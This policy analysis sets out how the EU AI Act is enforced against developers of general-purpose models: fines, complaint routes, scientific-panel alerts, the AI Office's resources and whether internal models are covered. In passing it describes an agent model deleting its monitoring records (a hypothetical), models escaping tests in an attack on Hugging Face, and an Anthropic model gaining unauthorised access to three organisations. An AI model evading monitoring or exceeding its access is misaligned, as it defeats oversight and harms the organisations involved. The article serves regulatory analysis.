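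Article 93 of the EU AI Act lets the European Commission ask a developer to comply with certain duties, to reduce a systemic risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. The Commission can ask a developer to reduce a systemic risk only after an evaluation has raised a "serious and substantiated concern". The Act calls all of these "requests", but the Commission can fine a developer that ignores one.

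The maximum fine is 3 per cent of the developer's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The European Commission's *Article 101* allows fines for intentionally or negligently breaching the rules, failing to answer a request, giving an incomplete or misleading answer, refusing access to a model, or failing to carry out a required measure. The EU amended the AI Act in July 2026 through the Digital Omnibus on AI, summarised in Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), but kept the same maximum.

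### How outsiders can bring a problem to the Office

Anyone can complain to the AI Office about a finished AI system that it supervises, such as a chatbot whose maker also built the underlying model, according to Latvia's central bank, Latvijas Banka. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) describes a separate channel for complaints about the models themselves, open only to companies that build products on them. A university researcher could therefore complain about ChatGPT but has no equivalent channel for the model behind it.

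Neither channel is anonymous. PPC Land's *EU AI Office opens three complaint routes covering Google and Meta systems* reports that complainants must identify themselves so that the Office can check whether they are entitled to complain. A third channel, for whistleblowers, allows anonymity. *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool* (Pingen, 2026) lists employees, contractors, shareholders and managers among those who may use it, so an embedded evaluator working under contract probably could. California, by contrast, removed contractors from SB 53's protection.

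The most promising route for a researcher is the scientific panel, a group of independent experts that advises the Office. The panel can issue a "qualified alert", a formal warning that a model poses a concrete risk at EU level or belongs in the systemic-risk class. The European Commission's *AI Scientific Panel* lists the panel's 60 members, most of them academics. They include Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning; Hobbhahn of Apollo Research; Miles Brundage, the first author of *Frontier AI Auditing*; and Hjalmar Wijk, who helped investigate the attack on Hugging Face.

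Members serve in a personal capacity and publish their interests. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) bars them from working for a developer or having a contract with one that could affect their independence. Apollo Research and METR agreed in November to send evaluators into OpenAI, so Hobbhahn and Wijk might have to stand aside from an alert about that company.

### From a researcher's finding to a binding decision

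Suppose a university researcher discovers that a released model, when it works as an agent, sometimes deletes the records its operator uses to monitor it. The researcher believes the developer knew and did nothing. Getting from that discovery to a fine takes eight steps.

| Step | Who decides | What is required |
|---|---|---|
| The researcher sends the finding to panel members | The researcher | Nothing, but the panel need not respond |
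| Members prepare an alert | Panel members, on their own initiative | A reasoned account of the facts |
| The panel seeks the developer's records | The AI Office, which can refuse | A request from the member leading the work, backed by a third of the panel |
| The panel issues the alert | The panel | A majority, or 31 of 60 members |
| The Commission takes up the case | The Commission, through the AI Office | Informing the AI Board |
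| The Office tests the model | The AI Office, with experts whom the Commission may appoint | Consulting the Board |
| The Commission requires a remedy | The Commission | Serious and substantiated concern, if the remedy is to reduce a systemic risk |
| The Commission fines a developer that refuses | The Commission | Preliminary findings and at least 21 days for the developer to reply |

The researcher has no vote at any stage. Three or more panel members could together ask for a public hearing and invite the researcher to give evidence, but the panel decides whether to issue the alert.

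Under Article 90 of the EU AI Act, the European Commission "may" use its powers after an alert from the scientific panel, so it could read the panel's evidence and do nothing. Ignoring an alert would be harder than ignoring a letter from an outsider, because 31 experts the Commission appointed would have put their reasons in writing.

Even if the tests confirmed the finding, the case might end without a fine. The developer could offer to add monitoring that the model cannot access, and the Commission could adopt a decision making that promise binding. If the developer then broke the promise, the Commission could reopen the case and move towards a fine, which it could not do over a broken voluntary commitment. The developer could challenge the fine at the EU's Court of Justice, which can cancel, reduce or increase it.

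### The first four months

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, three weeks after its powers began, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mätzler, a lawyer who represents developers, describes the Office's earlier approach as very cooperative. Developers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about their duties under Article 55.

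Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, confirmed to Euractiv that week that the Commission had used its new powers for the first time (*L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*). Some accounts date the requests to September because the Commission discussed them at a press briefing on 1 September. Boursorama's *IA : après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations* (2026) put the number of companies at "dozens", and TIC's en la Web's *Bruselas manda sus primeras cartas del AI Act* (2026) put it at more than thirty. The second, more precise figure comes from press accounts of the briefing. The Commission has not published a full list of recipients, according to Huxiu's *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026).

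The AI Office sent more than thirty requests, which TIC's en la Web divides into two sets. One concerned the safety of the most advanced models. The other, which included many of the requests, concerned copyright and transparency and went particularly to companies that had skipped voluntary talks with the Office or had not published summaries of their training data.

On 11 September, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier told reporters that in extreme cases the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models". *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) notes that the Commission had not previously raised a recall in public in connection with particular incidents. On 9 October, the scientific panel held a special meeting about loss of control, model monitoring and self-improving AI. The Commission has not announced any alert from the panel.

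In Dublin in October, Virkkunen said the requests covered "security, external evaluation and monitoring how models are used". Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) relays a Euronews report that the Office questioned the two companies about the attack on Hugging Face and about an Anthropic model that had gained unauthorised access to three organisations. The Office had judged that the documents the companies disclosed voluntarily were insufficient. It is unclear whether these questions were part of the August requests or later ones.

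By early December the Commission had not announced any model evaluations, required measures or fines under these powers. The public therefore knows that the Office has asked questions, but not what it learned or whether any developer changed its conduct as a result.

### Staff, money and testing contracts

In July 2026 the AI Office had 145 staff in six teams. According to Soares, 34 worked on regulation and compliance and 38 on AI safety. About half the staff did other work, including promoting European AI. The Commission proposed 38 more people for enforcement, but hiring them depends on the EU's 2027 budget. The Office appointed Alessandro Abate, an Oxford computer scientist and panel member, as its lead scientific adviser.

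A second-level audit of the kind that Brundage and colleagues want for the most advanced developers might take 5 to 15 full-time people per company. If all 38 members of the safety team did nothing else, they could cover between two and seven developers:

*38 ÷ 15 ≈ 2.5, and 38 ÷ 5 ≈ 7.6*

They could not staff a third-level audit, which requires 50 to 100 people, at even one company. If all the proposed recruits joined the team, it would double in size. Britain's AI Security Institute already had more than 100 technical staff in 2025.

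The Office reportedly started in 2024 with about €46.5 million, much of it moved from existing programmes, which had to cover more than enforcement. In 2025 it invited bids for about €9 million of technical help with AI safety, on subjects including chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control and manipulation. These contracts let it get expertise that it cannot hire quickly, but their total value is less than a twentieth of what Accenture alone plans to spend in an average year on evaluation work with Anthropic.

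The Digital Omnibus requires the Commission to give the Office adequate staff, money and technical resources, according to the European Parliament. It also gives the Office exclusive responsibility for more AI systems, so some of the new resources will go to overseeing those systems.

These resources seem adequate for reading every developer's documents and investigating one or two serious cases at a time, but they are too small for continuous checks of all the leading companies. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI drew a similar conclusion and told Soares that the Office should concentrate on the few developers with the most capable models. That would be a sensible use of 38 people, although a smaller company with poor safeguards might then escape attention for years.

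### The maximum fine compared with California's

OpenAI's revenue in 2025 was reportedly about $13 billion. Three per cent of that is $390 million, compared with SB 53's maximum of $1 million per violation. In the deterrence model, a developer watched by an outside evaluator has a 30 per cent chance of exposure, which would cost it $60 million in reputation and business. The EU's maximum fine raises its expected loss from $18 million to $135 million:

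*0.3 × (60 + 390) = 135*

That is enough to make a $100 million delay worthwhile, which no realistic SB 53 penalty would do. But the calculation assumes that the Commission always imposes the maximum fine on a developer it catches. The Commission must keep fines proportionate and take into account a developer's commitments under the Code. The delay is worthwhile only if the average fine is at least about $273 million, or 70 per cent of the maximum.

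The Commission's record under other laws suggests that the actual fine would be much lower. In July 2026 it announced an €890 million fine against Google under the Digital Markets Act, which regulates competition on large platforms. That law allows fines of up to 10 per cent of worldwide turnover, and Google's parent company took in about $400 billion in 2025, so the fine was roughly 2.5 per cent of the maximum. The same fraction of OpenAI's maximum would be about $10 million.

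| Penalty if caught | Amount, $ million | Expected loss, $ million |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 18 |
| SB 53, one violation at the maximum | 1 | 18.3 |
| AI Act, 2.5 per cent of the maximum | 10 | 21 |
| AI Act, maximum | 390 | 135 |

One case is weak evidence for predicting fines under a different law, but it shows that a high maximum penalty does not guarantee strong deterrence.

The Commission's power to have a model withdrawn from the EU market may worry a developer more than the fine. If the EU accounted for a fifth of OpenAI's sales, a share made up for illustration, losing that market for three months would cost the company about $650 million in revenue. The Commission would be reluctant to use this power, because European businesses that depend on the model would also suffer.

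### Speed and political pressure

Critics often complain that European regulation is slow, and the Commission's case against X supports them. The Commission opened proceedings in December 2023 and announced a €120 million fine two years later, a period in which a frontier developer can replace its best model several times.

Before opening a case under the AI Act, the Commission can order urgent interim measures, including keeping a model off the market, if there is a risk of serious damage and the evidence suggests a breach. These measures could take effect much sooner than a fine. However, the power appears in the Commission's own implementing regulation, not in the Act's articles on models. The Act authorised the Commission to write detailed arrangements and safeguards for fining developers, and a developer might argue in court that a new power to block a model goes beyond that. The Commission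 could reply that Article 93 already allows it to restrict a model.

Political pressure is harder to address through better procedure. Most frontier developers are American, and after the Google fine, President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and threatened that it would pay "a very big price". The AI Office is part of the Commission, whose leaders also negotiate trade with the United States, so the people who decide on a fine also have to consider tariffs. An agency with its own board and budget would be better protected from this pressure.

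The Commission announced the Google fine despite earlier criticism from Washington, which is some evidence that it can resist such pressure. SaferAI and other groups wrote to the Commission's leaders before August, urging them to use the new powers "with confidence and resolve". Touzet said the first three to six months would probably set the tone for years. So far the Commission has used only its power to request information, which carries the least political risk.

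### Dependence on what developers disclose

The Office starts from documents that developers write about themselves. Public scorecards rely on such documents too, but the Commission can punish a misleading answer and check it against the model. A whistleblower might also reveal what a company left out. The Office's decision to demand more from OpenAI and Anthropic suggests that it does not just accept what they volunteer.

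These checks work only if the Office has reason to suspect that an answer is incomplete. California's attorney general also had subpoena power and still accuses OpenAI of stonewalling. An office with 38 safety staff would need to choose which claims to test. Outside evaluators could help it choose, because they may have seen records that contradict a company's account. Their contracts would have to let them share those records, and Apollo Research and METR could reasonably ask for that in their next negotiations with a developer.

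### Models that never reach the market

The hardest legal question is whether the Act covers the main model in the attack on Hugging Face. *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026) questions whether it covers models that escape from tests, and *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that lawyers disagree about how far the Act reaches.

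The argument that the Act does not apply rests on how it defines a general-purpose model. IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act* explains that this definition excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the EU market. OpenAI never intended to release the internal model behind most of the attack, so the Act, read literally, may impose no duty to assess that model's risks.

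The Commission has at least three replies to the argument that the Act exempts models before release. First, GPT-5.6 Sol also took part and was on sale, so the duties plainly cover its share of the attack. Second, Article 55 requires developers to deal with risks from the "development" of a covered model, which would make little sense if everything before release were exempt. Third, OpenAI notified the EU of the attack under the Act, according to Euractiv, though that may have been only a precaution.

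The third argument comes from an explanatory passage in the Act, summarised in the European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024). A model can count as being on the market if its developer builds it into a system and puts that system into service. Purely internal uses are excepted if they affect nobody's rights and are not essential to a product, but this exception does not apply to models with systemic risk. A powerful model that a company uses to write its code might therefore fall under the Act even if no customer uses it.

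This argument has weaknesses. Explanatory passages cannot override an article, and testing a model looks more like research than like putting it into service. A company could also keep the model on American computers for American staff, making it hard to show that the company had put anything into service in the EU. The European Commission's *General FAQ* acknowledges that only the Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, and a ruling could take years.

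Legislators could settle the matter sooner by making training or internal use a trigger for the duties. Huxiu notes that development already triggers duties under an Illinois law on AI safety. Until the EU makes a similar change, the Commission can compel answers about models on sale, but developers can dispute its right to test internal models, which are often the most capable.
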